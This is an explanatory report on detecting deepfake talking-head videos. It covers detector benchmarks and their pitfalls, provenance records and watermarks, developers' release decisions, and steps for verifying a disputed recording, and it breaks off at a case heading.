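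Accuracy, the share of all videos that a detector labels correctly, gave a very different ranking. TALL had the highest accuracy of the 17, at 88.5%, but also the lowest AUC, at 0.36. Eight out of every nine videos in the collection are fake, so a program that called everything fake would be right 88.9% of the time. TALL seems to have called nearly everything fake, and it tended to give genuine videos higher scores than fakes. A detector's accuracy is impressive only if it is clearly higher than such a program's accuracy on the same videos.

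The researchers then trained four of the detectors on fakes from the same eight generators and tested them on people who did not appear in the training videos. Xception is an ordinary image network, and FTCN looks for inconsistencies over time.

| Detector | AUC before this training | AUC after it | Recall after it, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.60 | 0.9998 | 98.5% |
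| FTCN | 0.65 | 0.995 | 37.0% |
| TALL | 0.36 | 0.999 | 90.0% |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.60 | 0.9999 | 97.8% |

Fewer than 5,000 training videos were enough for this improvement. The untrained detectors' poor results therefore don't mean that modern talking heads contain no detectable traces.

Xiong and colleagues found much the same with TalkingHeadBench, which contains 2,994 fakes from eight generators and 2,312 genuine videos. They had discarded about 63% of the fakes they made, including any that four existing detectors all rated at least 90% likely to be fake, so the remaining fakes were unusually hard to detect. After training on other fakes from the same generators, the detector LipFD had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on each of six generators.

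The researchers also withheld one generator at a time from training. At a false positive rate of 1%, TALL caught an average of 99% of fakes when only the people were new, 93% when only the generator was new and 87% when both were. It did much worse than average on one generator, EMOPortraits. After training on other EMOPortraits fakes, TALL caught 188 with high confidence, but when trained without any, it missed 72 of those 188. In the same test with LivePortrait, it missed only 5 of 168.

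Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Forensics Adapter's recall at a 0.1% false positive rate stayed above 85% whichever generator they withheld from training, except FLOAT, the only one of the eight that uses flow matching. Training on recent talking-head videos seems to help a detector recognize fakes from many new tools, but not reliably from one that works differently.

### When real and fake videos show the same person

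A score near 1 doesn't prove that a detector has learned to find traces of synthesis. In the main FairTalking-Bench test, the genuine videos and the fakes show different people, and the fakes all start from photographs in a separate collection. A detector could get nearly every answer right by learning to tell apart the two groups of people or the two sources of pictures.

Wu and colleagues checked this by making fakes that each had the same speaker and soundtrack as a genuine video. On one such set, the AUC of the four trained detectors fell to between 0.42 and 0.55. The researchers then kept the genuine videos, soundtracks and generators the same and changed only the starting pictures. Every detector scored at least 0.98 when the pictures showed other people, but all four were close to guessing when the pictures showed the genuine speakers.

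The researchers repeated the test with 126 volunteers, who supplied 378 genuine videos. The detectors' AUC on these videos and 3,024 matching fakes ranged from 0.38 to 0.50.

Wu and colleagues think the detectors had partly learned to use identity as a shortcut. That is plausible, but the starting pictures also differed in type. Those of other people were high-quality photographs, while those of the genuine speakers were frames from their own videos, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the look of the photographs. Either explanation is a problem for anyone checking for impersonation, because a convincing fake of a chief executive will resemble genuine footage of that executive in both identity and look.

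A detector can also use the background as a shortcut. Xiong and colleagues examined TALL's mistakes on EMOPortraits and found that it had focused on the background, both in the real videos it flagged as fake and in the fakes it missed. In one fake it caught, it had focused on the neck, where EMOPortraits often leaves flaws, so areas outside the face can also contain evidence of fakery.

### What retraining can destroy

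The DeepSpeak dataset helps address the doubt about shortcuts, because its genuine and fake videos show the same group of people. Barrington and colleagues trained GenConViT on part of the dataset and tested it on people who were not in the training videos. It correctly classified 91% of the genuine videos and 96% of the fakes, so it was probably detecting real traces of forgery. However, most of the tools used to make DeepSpeak's fakes edit existing footage, so the result is weaker evidence that GenConViT can detect portrait animation.

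The researchers also measured how this training affected GenConViT's performance on Celeb-DF, the older collection of face swaps that the detector's developers had used to test it.

| Training | Celeb-DF: genuine videos recognised | Celeb-DF: fakes caught | DeepSpeak: genuine videos recognised | DeepSpeak: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 56.7% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 39.2% |
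| DeepSpeak only | 4.5% | 100% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| Original training, then DeepSpeak | 9.0% | 99.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |

After the extra training, GenConViT flagged 91% of the genuine videos in Celeb-DF as fake. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on new examples changes the same parameters that hold what the network learned before, and the training no longer penalises mistakes on the old examples. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples in with the new, but they will notice it only if they repeat the old tests and include genuine videos. GenConViT caught a slightly larger share of the old fakes after the extra training, so testing on those alone would have missed the problem.

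A summary score can also hide the damage. Barrington and colleagues report that LipFD kept an F1 score of about 0.7 on both collections after extra training, but note its strong bias towards calling videos fake. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. If half the videos are fake, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. LipFD was not far from doing that, as it recognised only 28% of the genuine videos in DeepSpeak and 3% of those in its original test set.

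GenConViT's F1 on its old test set was 0.2, although its mistakes there were much like LipFD's. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have calculated F1 for real videos with one detector and for fakes with the other, so the two scores aren't comparable. The separate results for real and fake videos are much more informative.

### Low recall behind a high AUC

TalkingHeadBench shows that a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes when the false positive rate is kept low. Xiong and colleagues trained seven detectors on videos from the benchmark's generators, then tested them on new people. On fakes that AniPortrait had animated from sound, the detector DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99, but it caught 58% of them at a false positive rate of 1% and only 6% at 0.1%. Another detector, TALL, had an AUC of 1.00 after rounding and caught all of the same fakes at both rates.

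A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most fakes at a strict threshold, because AUC gives equal weight to every pair of one genuine and one fake video, while the threshold depends on the few genuine videos with the highest scores. Suppose a tester has 1,000 genuine videos and wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector can then flag at most one of them, so the threshold must be at least the second-highest genuine score. If two genuine videos score above most of the fakes, the detector will miss most of the fakes. Those two videos appear in only 0.2% of the pairs, so they barely affect the AUC.

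MM-Det, another of the seven detectors, had the same problem as DeepFake-Adapter. Its AUC on LivePortrait fakes was 0.91, but it caught only 28% of them at a false positive rate of 1% and 4% at 0.1%. TALL caught at least 96% of fakes from each of the six generators at the 0.1% rate when it had trained on that generator. When neither EMOPortraits nor the people in the videos were in its training data, TALL still had an AUC of 0.97 but caught only 48% of the fakes.

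### Fakes that people met online

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects material that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most of it came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that first opened to journalists and fact-checkers. The 45 hours of video include 49 languages. People often submitted clips because they couldn't judge them by eye, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary sample of online video.

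Three openly available video detectors did far worse on this material than on the collections their developers had used. GenConViT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63, FTCN's from 0.87 to 0.50 and StyleFlow's from 0.95 to 0.51. The last two are at or near the level of guessing. The average fall for video is 50% according to the paper's abstract, but about 41% by these figures.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT's AUC recovered to 0.82, with an accuracy of 75%, but StyleFlow's reached only 0.56. The best of six commercial video models, tested in December 2024, had an AUC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 78%. The researchers' contracts with the suppliers prevented them from naming it.

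Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining reduced the gap to 5%, which fits the evidence that unfamiliar generators are a large part of the problem. After retraining, accuracy was still 17% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and 35% lower on videos with changes outside the face.

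*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) audited three commercial video detectors using political deepfakes from social media. The tests were run in September 2025 on 173 clips. The paper lists 146 fakes and 27 genuine clips, but its published percentages fit 141 and 32. The share of genuine clips flagged in the table is calculated from those percentages.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
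|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 89% | Unclear | 77% | 0.45 |
| AI or Not | 83% | 59% | 75% | 0.59 |
| Hive Moderation | 34% | 9% | 45% | 0.78 |
| Calling every clip fake | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0.50 |

All three tools were less accurate than a program that calls every clip fake. Such a program would be useless, so the comparison reflects the limits of accuracy as a measure as much as the performance of the tools. Hive had the lowest accuracy but the highest AUC, which suggests that its threshold was too high for this material. The paper states at one point that Hive tended to flag genuine videos, but its own figures show the opposite, with Hive passing 66% of the fakes as genuine.

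The audit was also a harsh test because Lin and colleagues counted simple edits as fake, and suppliers may not have designed their tools to catch those. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, had an AUC of 0.85 when the researchers gave it ten frames from each clip, higher than any of the specialised tools. Its knowledge of politics may have helped, for example in identifying implausible scenes.

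Both studies show that a detector can score well on a laboratory dataset and poorly on the clips people actually ask about. Suppliers update their products often, so neither study is a guide to which detector to buy now.

Poor picture quality is another reason for the gap. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's still-image detector on a collection of face swaps published by Sumsub. Its AUC was 0.94 on the original pictures, 0.86 after compression and 0.80 after the pictures were shrunk to 128 pixels. The top detector on FairTalking-Bench, which was trained on self-blended images, scored 0.86 in tests by Sumsub's researchers but only 0.36 after they shrank the pictures.

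Lin and colleagues, however, found that more compression or blurring made little difference to most of the academic detectors they tested. They suggest this was because the clips had already lost much of their detail on social media. If so, a supplier who claims that a detector withstands compression should be able to show results for clean originals as well as compressed copies.

### Differences between groups of people

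Some groups may face more false alarms than others. Wu and colleagues found that training on videos balanced by race, gender and age, rather than unbalanced ones, helped all four detectors, including TALL. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall rose from 80% to 98% for Forensics Adapter, from 88% to 99% for Xception and from 29% to 37% for FTCN.

The researchers also compared eight groups defined by race and gender. For each detector, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in either the share of fakes caught or the share of genuine videos recognised. Balanced training cut this gap from 22 to 11 percentage points for TALL, but barely changed it for Forensics Adapter, where it was already about 6 points.

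The evidence on race is mixed. In one analysis, accuracy was lowest for Black people and highest for White people with nearly all eight generators. In another, which covered only FTCN at a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall was highest for fakes of Black people (45%) and lowest for fakes of White people (33%), though the margins of error overlapped. Both results could be right, because accuracy also counts false alarms, whereas recall does not, but they don't show which group a given detector will serve worst.

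The choice of threshold can also affect whether a detector catches fakes of men and women at different rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, FTCN caught 43% of the fakes of men and 31% of those of women. At 1%, it caught 89% of both.

False alarm rates are especially hard to compare between groups because the samples are small. The test portion contains 291 genuine videos, or about 36 for each of the eight groups, so one mistake changes a group's false positive rate by nearly 3 percentage points. The researchers also divided people by age, which left about six genuine videos in each of 48 groups. Xception and FTCN both flagged every genuine video in at least one of these groups, but that may involve only a few people.

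The language spoken in a video also affects detection. Wu and colleagues trained the four detectors on fakes with English speech, then tested them on new fakes with Chinese and Spanish speech. AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.86 and 0.97 for Chinese and between 0.81 and 0.89 for Spanish. They made no new genuine videos for this test, so the results don't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag genuine videos in those languages.

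### What a flag means when fakes are rare

In July 2026, Miyachi and Uys published a test of BitMind's own product on 385 fake and 429 genuine clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024. The company's general video model had an AUC of 0.82. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 24% of the fakes.

What a flag from this detector means depends on how common fakes are among the videos it checks. If *p* is the share of videos that are fake, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

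share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags 24 of the fakes and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 genuine videos. Now suppose a newsroom or forensic service checks 100,000 videos that someone already suspects, and half are fake.

| Result | 100 fakes in 100,000 videos | 50,000 fakes in 100,000 videos |
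|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 24 | 12,000 |
| Genuine videos flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.3% | 96% |
| Fakes missed | 76 | 38,000 |
| Share of unflagged videos that are fake | 0.08% | 43% |

The detector is the same in both columns. On the platform, about 98% of its flags are wrong, so removing flagged videos automatically would mostly remove genuine ones. Flags could still help decide which videos a person checks first, since a flagged video is about 23 times as likely to be fake as an average one. In the newsroom, a flag is strong evidence that a video is fake, but the lack of one is not reassuring, because 43% of unflagged videos are fake.

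Even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, the 999 false alarms would still make up 91% of its flags. Lowering the threshold would make matters worse. At BitMind's default setting, the model caught 58% of the fakes in the test but flagged 14% of the genuine clips. On the platform, those rates would produce about 58 correct flags and 13,700 false alarms.

The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about four mistakes in 429 genuine clips. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25% to 2.4%, which would mean between 250 and 2,400 false alarms on the platform. The test clips were also unusually hard, so the detector might do better on ordinary video.

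People may also misread the score for a single video. Miyachi and Uys found that about 87% of test items scoring around 0.65 were fake, not the 65% that the score suggests. Their still-image detector was instead badly overconfident on Sumsub's altered face swaps. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of real and fake videos in the data used to calibrate it, so a score of 0.9 can imply a different probability for ordinary uploads than for clips already under suspicion.

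### Questions for a supplier

- What recall does the detector reach at a false positive rate the customer can tolerate, and how many genuine videos did the supplier test? To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a supplier needs about 3,000 genuine videos without a single false alarm.
- Which generators made the test fakes, and which of them also supplied training examples? The answer should include versions and dates. The supplier should also have looked for near-copies of training videos in the test set, as Miyachi and Uys did for their face-video tests.
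- Do the same people appear in the genuine videos and the fakes, with similar cameras and backgrounds? If not, the supplier should repeat the test with matched videos.
- Were the test files like the customer's own? An employer that interviews people online needs results for compressed video calls, including genuine calls with poor connections.
- How many files did the detector refuse to judge? Chandra and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both left such files out of their scores, and Incode rejects files in which it finds no face or only a small one. A detector can look better than it is by refusing the hardest cases.
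- How many genuine videos from each group of people did the supplier test, and how many did the detector flag? The raw counts reveal whether a difference rests on two mistakes or two hundred.
- Did the supplier repeat its old tests after the latest update? The customer should see the results for genuine videos and fakes separately, and should be able to keep the previous version if the new one does worse.
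- Who chose the default threshold, and for what mix of real and fake videos? The customer should be able to see the raw score and change the threshold.
- Can the customer run a trial before buying? Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the nine image tools they tested were below 65%. A useful trial includes plenty of the customer's own genuine footage and recent fakes that the supplier has not seen.

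## Marks and limits set at the source

Most detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. A camera maker, publisher or developer can also mark a video on purpose, with a signed record attached to the file or a signal hidden in the picture. A mark gives an examiner something definite to check, but only if someone chose to add one. Developers also decide who may use a generator and on what terms, which affects how many unmarked fakes exist.

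### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Products usually show these records under the name Content Credentials.

The standard relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different code. Each record has three parts:

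- Assertions are separate statements about the file. One may name the camera, for example, and another may state that an AI model generated the picture. One assertion contains a hash of the video itself.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The signature covers the claim. The signer makes it with a private key, and a certificate states whose key it is.

The signer is usually the company behind the camera, editing program or AI service, so a valid signature from a phone's software doesn't identify who was holding the phone. A broadcaster can also sign its own footage, and that signature shows who published it. Verification software checks the certificate against a list of trusted issuers, because anyone can create a key and a certificate in any name.

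### How a change to the file shows

Suppose a broadcaster signs an interview, and a forger then uses lip-sync software to change the words. The video no longer matches the hash in its record. If the forger replaces that hash with a new one, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to match breaks the signature, and the forger can't make a new one without the broadcaster's private key. The forger could sign with a different key, but the record would then show another signer or fail the check against trusted issuers.

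It is much easier to delete the record. The fake then looks like any of the countless genuine videos that never had one.

Legitimate editing also changes files, so editing software that supports C2PA adds a new record and keeps the old one inside it. An examiner can then follow the history back to the original. The history has a gap wherever someone used a program that doesn't support the standard.

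A valid record shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but the signed statements may still be false. For example, a camera pointed at a screen can sign its recording of a fake video. Nikon had a worse problem in September 2025, when a photographer found that its Z6III would sign another camera's picture if he loaded that picture through the multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

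### What platforms do with the record

Social platforms usually compress a video again after upload, which changes the data, so the original hash no longer matches. A platform can check the record before compressing the video, label the post and sign a new record for the compressed copy. But many platforms discard the record along with the file's other metadata, which can include private details such as location.

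The Washington Post tested eight platforms in October 2025 with a video from OpenAI's Sora, a generator that attached Content Credentials to its output. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. That autumn, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own generators.

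Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms can change how they handle marked files. To find out what a particular platform does now, an examiner can upload a marked file, download it again and check whether the mark is still there.

### How a video watermark works

A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that a matching reader can find. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive when a platform discards the metadata. In a typical modern system, one neural network adds a faint pattern to each frame and another reads it:

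*y* = *x* + *α* × *w*(*x*, *m*)

Here *x* is the original frame, *m* is a message in bits, *w* is the pattern that represents the message in that frame, and *α* sets the pattern's strength. A stronger pattern survives more damage but is easier to see. Developers train the two networks together and compress, crop, blur or resize the marked frames as they pass from one network to the other, so the networks learn patterns that survive these changes.

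The reader returns a string of bits even for a video without a watermark, and about half of them match the expected message by chance. The operator has to decide how many matches count as a detection. For a 48-bit message, the probability that at least 41 bits match by chance is:

*P* = [C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003

C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 bits match. The system can misread up to seven bits and still have a false positive rate of about 3 in 10 million, provided that unmarked videos give random bits. The detectors in earlier tests performed poorly even at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

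A video also repeats the message many times. If the reader gets a bit right in only 60% of frames, a majority vote over 101 frames, or about four seconds, is right about 98% of the time. That figure assumes errors in different frames are independent, but compression tends to damage neighbouring frames in similar ways, so the real gain is smaller.

### Compression, cropping and deliberate removal

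Watermarks in still images can survive heavy cropping. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained the decoder of an image generator to put a 48-bit watermark in every picture it produces. After cropping the pictures to a tenth of their content, they could still detect the watermark in more than 90% of them, at a false positive rate below one in a million. Watermarks are harder to preserve in video because its compression also discards detail that changes little between frames.

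Deliberate removal threatens watermarks more than ordinary editing does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked pictures and then used a generative model to clean them up. The pictures looked nearly the same afterwards, but the model had redrawn the fine detail that held the watermark. The attack removed more than 90% of the watermarks made with a system called RivaGAN, which had withstood almost all of the older attacks they tried.

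Visible marks are even easier to remove. Sora stamped a moving logo on its videos, but within about a week of the app's launch, 404 Media reported that websites were offering to erase it.

Someone also has to run the software that reads a watermark. Since December 2025, Google has let people use its Gemini app to check a video for SynthID, the watermark in output from Google's generators. The app can't read other companies' watermarks, so an examiner may need to try several readers. A public reader also helps forgers, who can keep altering a video until the reader no longer finds the watermark. If a company keeps its reader private, outsiders have to trust the results the company reports.

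C2PA allows a watermark and a signed record to be used together. The watermark can contain an identifier that leads to a copy of the record in a database, even after a platform has removed the record from the file. An examiner then has to compare the video with the original, because the watermark may also have survived a dishonest edit.

### What a missing mark means

| What the examiner finds | What it supports | What it leaves open |
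|---|---|---|
| A valid record from a broadcaster | The broadcaster signed this exact file | Whether the broadcaster was mistaken |
| A valid record from a camera | The file has not changed since the camera signed it | Whether the camera filmed a real scene |
| A valid record or watermark from an AI generator | The generator probably made at least part of the video | Which part, and who asked for it |
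| A record that doesn't match the file | The file changed after the signing | Whether the cause was forgery or routine compression |
| No mark | Very little | Whether the file ever had one |

An AI watermark is strong but not conclusive evidence that a video is AI-generated, because someone who learns to copy the pattern could add it to genuine footage to make it look fake.

How strongly a missing mark suggests that a clip is genuine depends on how many fakes have one. Suppose half of the clips that a newsroom checks are fake, 30% of the fakes have a readable AI mark, and no genuine clip does. Of the clips without a mark, 41% are fake, only slightly below the original 50%. If 90% of fakes had a readable mark, the figure would fall to 9%.

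Even that would help little against deliberate fraud, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. The 9% is an average over all fakes, including those by people who never tried to hide that their videos were fake. Marks are therefore much better for identifying casual AI videos than for exposing impostors.

A watermark is especially hard to enforce once people can download the generator. If a separate program adds the mark to the finished video, a user can delete that step. Building the mark into the decoder, as Fernandez and colleagues did, makes it harder to bypass, but a user may be able to substitute an unmarked decoder. Lu and colleagues built AsymTalker on Wan2.1, a public video model, and left its decoder unchanged. Even if they had released AsymTalker with a marked decoder, the unmarked original would still be available.

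### Withholding a model

Microsoft took the most cautious course with VASA-1, stating on the project's page in 2024 that it had no plans to release a demo, product, API or further implementation details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with proper regulation. Apart from the Mona Lisa, the portraits on the page were AI-generated, so the examples didn't impersonate anyone.

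Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders unless it leaks, but they can still learn how it works if the developers publish a detailed paper, as Microsoft's researchers did. A capable team can sometimes rebuild part of a model from the paper alone. Ki and colleagues did this with the motion generator of INFP, an earlier conversational avatar that its developers had not released, so that they could compare INFP with Avatar Forcing.

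The rebuilt version worked well, with a lip-sync score of 6.5 on a collection of real conversations, compared with 6.7 for Avatar Forcing and 6.9 for the genuine videos. Its picture quality was almost the same as Avatar Forcing's. It may still differ from the original INFP, which Ki and colleagues could compare only through published demonstration videos. They also had an advantage, because the lead author had already developed the software they used to encode and draw the face. A criminal without such skills would find a paper much less useful.

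### What developers promise and what they release

Papers on talking heads now often include a statement about misuse. Developers could take many of the recommended measures themselves.

Ki and colleagues warn of identity spoofing and malicious deepfakes, and write that watermarks and a restricted licence can help. SourcePulse's *AvatarForcing*, a summary of the project's code repository, describes downloadable model files and code to run them. According to the summary, the repository's introductory page doesn't state a licence. The summary doesn't mention a watermark, but it could have left one out.

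Copyright law generally reserves copying and modification to the owner, so the lack of a licence doesn't let people use the software however they like. But without a licence, users never see a rule against impersonation. The release is also limited in practice, because it contains only a basic program for generating video, and a user who wants a live conversation has to build the rest.

The model has already spread beyond its developers' control. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the page *AvatarForcing checkpoints (mirror)* offers a copy that another user posted because Google Drive limits downloads of large files. The two files total 795 megabytes, less than many films. The page refers users to the original authors' terms, and the site doesn't count downloads of this copy. If Ki and colleagues withdrew their own files, this copy would remain, and nobody could say how many others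 existed.

Lu and colleagues describe a more careful plan for AsymTalker. They provide code and instructions to reproduce the work, but will release large datasets only after checking them for licensing, privacy and safety problems. Their terms prohibit impersonation, harassment and deceptive political or commercial use. They also tell users to obtain consent and disclose that videos are synthetic, and they promise a way to contact them with takedown requests. The listed safeguards don't include a watermark, so they depend mostly on users' cooperation.

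In *FreeTalk*, Nocentini, Besnier and colleagues (2026) promise to release their code and trained model after peer review, under a licence that forbids animating real people without consent. They argue that their system is harder to misuse because it animates a 3D scan of a face instead of a photograph. This is reasonable, since few people have published a scan of their head.

*GaussianHeadTalk* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls for robust watermarking and detection, but its method includes neither. The method needs a video of the target, and each of the ten people in the tests had at least four minutes of footage. Needing this footage would protect many private individuals, but hardly any politicians or executives.

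| System | What the developers recommend or promise | What they provide or describe |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar Forcing, Ki and colleagues | Watermarks, a restricted licence and use of the output to train detectors | Public model and code, with no licence on the introductory page according to SourcePulse |
| AsymTalker, Lu and colleagues | Terms against impersonation, and an audit before data release | Code and instructions for reproducing the work |
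| FreeTalk, Nocentini and colleagues | A licence against animating people without consent | A commitment to release the model after peer review |
| GaussianHeadTalk, Agarwal and colleagues | Watermarking and detection | A method without either |
| FaceGAN, Han and colleagues | Awareness and discussion of the risks | A method that outputs movement, with no renderer to draw the face |

These statements may be sincere. A university team may lack the money to run a hosted service or enforce a licence, and a watermark that users can delete may seem pointless. But an ethics statement is best read as a plan and checked against the released files before anyone relies on it.

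A restricted licence has some effect. Companies and universities usually follow licences because they can be sued, and a licence gives the developer grounds to ask a website to remove a product that breaks its terms. But it is unlikely to deter the sellers of scam software such as Haotian AI.

### Consent checks for real people's likenesses

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can ask for evidence that the person shown has agreed. The weakest check is a box the user ticks. A stronger check is for the company to have the person record a statement, then compare the face and voice with the material the user uploaded. If the service chooses the words of the statement at random, an old recording won't pass.

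Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented. These services clone only voices, but a forger can add a cloned voice to a talking-head video made elsewhere. A video company's strict consent check is therefore of limited use if a voice-cloning company asks users only to tick a box.

OpenAI's Sora app required people to record themselves speaking and moving their heads before anyone could put their likeness in a video, and then let them choose who could use it. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and benefits from such findings, reported that it had defeated the check within 24 hours using public footage of well-known people. The weakness is plausible because the check depends on confirming that the right person is in front of the camera, and a good enough deepfake can fool it.

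Software on a user's own computer can't enforce such a check for long, because the user can remove the check. Legal duties to mark content are also harder to apply to someone with a downloaded model than to a company.

Consent from the person shown also doesn't cover the people whose videos trained the model. In *CapTalk*, Chu, Gan and colleagues (2026) plan to release facial movements and descriptions drawn from 24,441 clips from YouTube videos. Lu and colleagues used public web videos only if the platform's terms or the creator's licence allowed research, but the uploader's permission doesn't necessarily mean that everyone in the video agreed.

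### The case for openness

Detector builders need fakes from new generators to train on. Wu and colleagues' tests showed that such training examples are especially important for detecting FLOAT's fakes, and Avatar Forcing encodes a face and its movement with the same design as FLOAT. Ki and colleagues' invitation to train detectors on their output could therefore be more useful than a general warning about misuse.

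A developer can share a model's videos without sharing the model, which gives defenders training examples with almost no help to forgers. But researchers who have only a fixed set of videos can't design their own tests. Wu and colleagues, for example, had to run the generators to make their matched fakes of the genuine speakers.

Public access also allowed Segna and colleagues to find that Avatar Forcing fooled raters more often than the other portrait animation tools they tested. Nobody outside Microsoft can run the same test on VASA-1, which the company has withheld. The public therefore knows more about the dangers of Avatar Forcing than about those of VASA-1, but criminals can also use Avatar Forcing.

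Open models have benefits beyond detection. Lu and colleagues mention cheaper educational video and avatars for people who can't easily appear on camera. Small research groups can check published claims and improve on them, which they can't do if only a few companies have the models. Ki and colleagues had to rebuild INFP because there was no official version to test.

A developer could keep most of the defensive benefit by giving vetted researchers access to a hosted model that marks everything it makes. This would cost money, require someone to decide who qualifies, and do little for the small groups and ordinary users who benefit from open release. For a system that can imitate a stranger from one photograph, hosted access still seems a better first step than posting the model and asking others to build defences.

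### Whether one developer's restraint matters

The effect of withholding a model depends on the best alternative a forger can get. Public tools such as LivePortrait already existed in 2024, although LivePortrait needs a video of an actor, while VASA-1 needed only sound. By 2026, someone who wanted a live avatar could choose among several public systems, including AVTR-1 and Avatar Forcing. Continuing to withhold VASA-1 now probably prevents very little fraud.

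Building a new system has also become cheaper. In *EmbodiedHead*, Zhang, Shen and Li (2026) trained a speech-driven avatar on two consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090s) with 27.2 hours of video. It runs at 59 frames a second on one GPU. They used an existing renderer with public code that can build an avatar from a single picture. They acknowledge that their system shows less facial detail than the best alternatives, so their result doesn't prove that anyone can match the leading systems at home.

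AsymTalker needed more computing. Lu and colleagues report about 1,920 GPU-hours for the slow teacher model and 768 for the fast one. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, the total would be about $2,700, excluding failed attempts and the work of preparing 217 hours of video. An organised fraud group could afford that but would have little reason to spend the money when finished models are free.

Withholding a model matters more when its developer is well ahead of everyone else. Even a year's delay gives banks time to change their procedures and detector builders time to prepare, provided they know what is coming. The developer can warn them by publishing results and sharing sample output. Once someone releases an equivalent model, withholding the original mainly hinders researchers.

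It also matters whether others can build on the model. Hugging Face's *Lip Forcing* offers a real-time lip-sync generator as a single file that combines Wan, an adapted version of OmniAvatar and a fast model trained to imitate the result. AsymTalker is also built on Wan. A decision by the developers of a widely used base model therefore affects many later systems they will never see, and they can't reverse it once people have downloaded the files.

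Finally, a developer can withhold the parts that make a tool easy to use. Avatar Forcing's public code does not include a ready-made program for live calls, so anyone who wants to misuse it has some work to do first. Haotian AI's sales suggest that criminals will pay for convenience, so leaving it out of a free release probably still deters some of them.

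## Reaching a verdict on a disputed recording

A fake may have no watermark and may get past a detector, so a newsroom, investigator or court usually has to combine several weaker clues. It helps to start with the recording's history, because a detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the file has been compressed, and searching for the original sometimes makes the score unnecessary.

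### The order of work

1. Find the earliest copy. The examiner saves the post in case it disappears, then runs single frames through a reverse image search and looks for distinctive phrases from the soundtrack. An early copy has usually lost less detail. The search may also turn up the forger's material, such as the original video behind a lip-sync deepfake or a photograph that matches the first frame of an animated portrait.
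2. Trace who recorded it. The account that posted a clip has often copied it from somewhere else. Someone who really filmed an event can usually say where they stood and send the original file, along with others from the same few minutes.
3. Check the place and time. Buildings, shadows and weather can be compared with maps and records, but a talking head may show only a wall. Face swaps and lip-sync deepfakes keep the real room, so a matching office doesn't clear the clip.
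4. Look for other footage of the event. A speech to a crowd should have left many recordings, whereas a private conversation may have left none.
5. Read any marks. A valid provenance record can identify who signed the file.
6. Consult detectors and experts. By this stage the examiner can give them the best available copy and genuine footage of the same person for comparison.

The examiner should also ask the person shown whether the recording is genuine. A denial is weak evidence that it is fake, because people deny genuine recordings too, but an admission that harms the speaker is much stronger evidence that it is real.

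### What settles the matter and what shifts the odds

An older video that matches the disputed clip everywhere except around the mouth can establish that the clip is fake. The dates need checking, though, because someone could try to discredit a genuine clip by altering it and presenting the altered version as the original. A second recording, made from another angle by someone with no link to the first person filming, is about as strong as evidence that the clip is genuine, since a forger would have to fake both recordings consistently.

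Proof that the speaker was somewhere else on the claimed date shows that the claimed date or place is wrong. The video may still be genuine footage of an earlier event, so this proof doesn't establish that it is synthetic.

Most other findings only shift the odds. They include missing metadata, an uploader who stops replying, an odd blink and a detector's score. The effect of each one is:

*odds of a fake after* = *odds before* × (*chance of the finding if fake* / *chance of the finding if genuine*)

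Suppose an editor starts with even odds that a clip is fake. The uploader refuses to send the original file, which the editor thinks is three times as likely if the clip is fake as if it is real. Nobody else has footage of the event, which seems four times as likely if the clip is fake. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the clip is fake.

That calculation assumes the two findings are independent. If the event took place somewhere dangerous, the same fear could explain both the uploader's silence and the lack of other footage, and the editor would have counted one clue twice. The same problem arises when two detectors trained on similar fakes give the same result.

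### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

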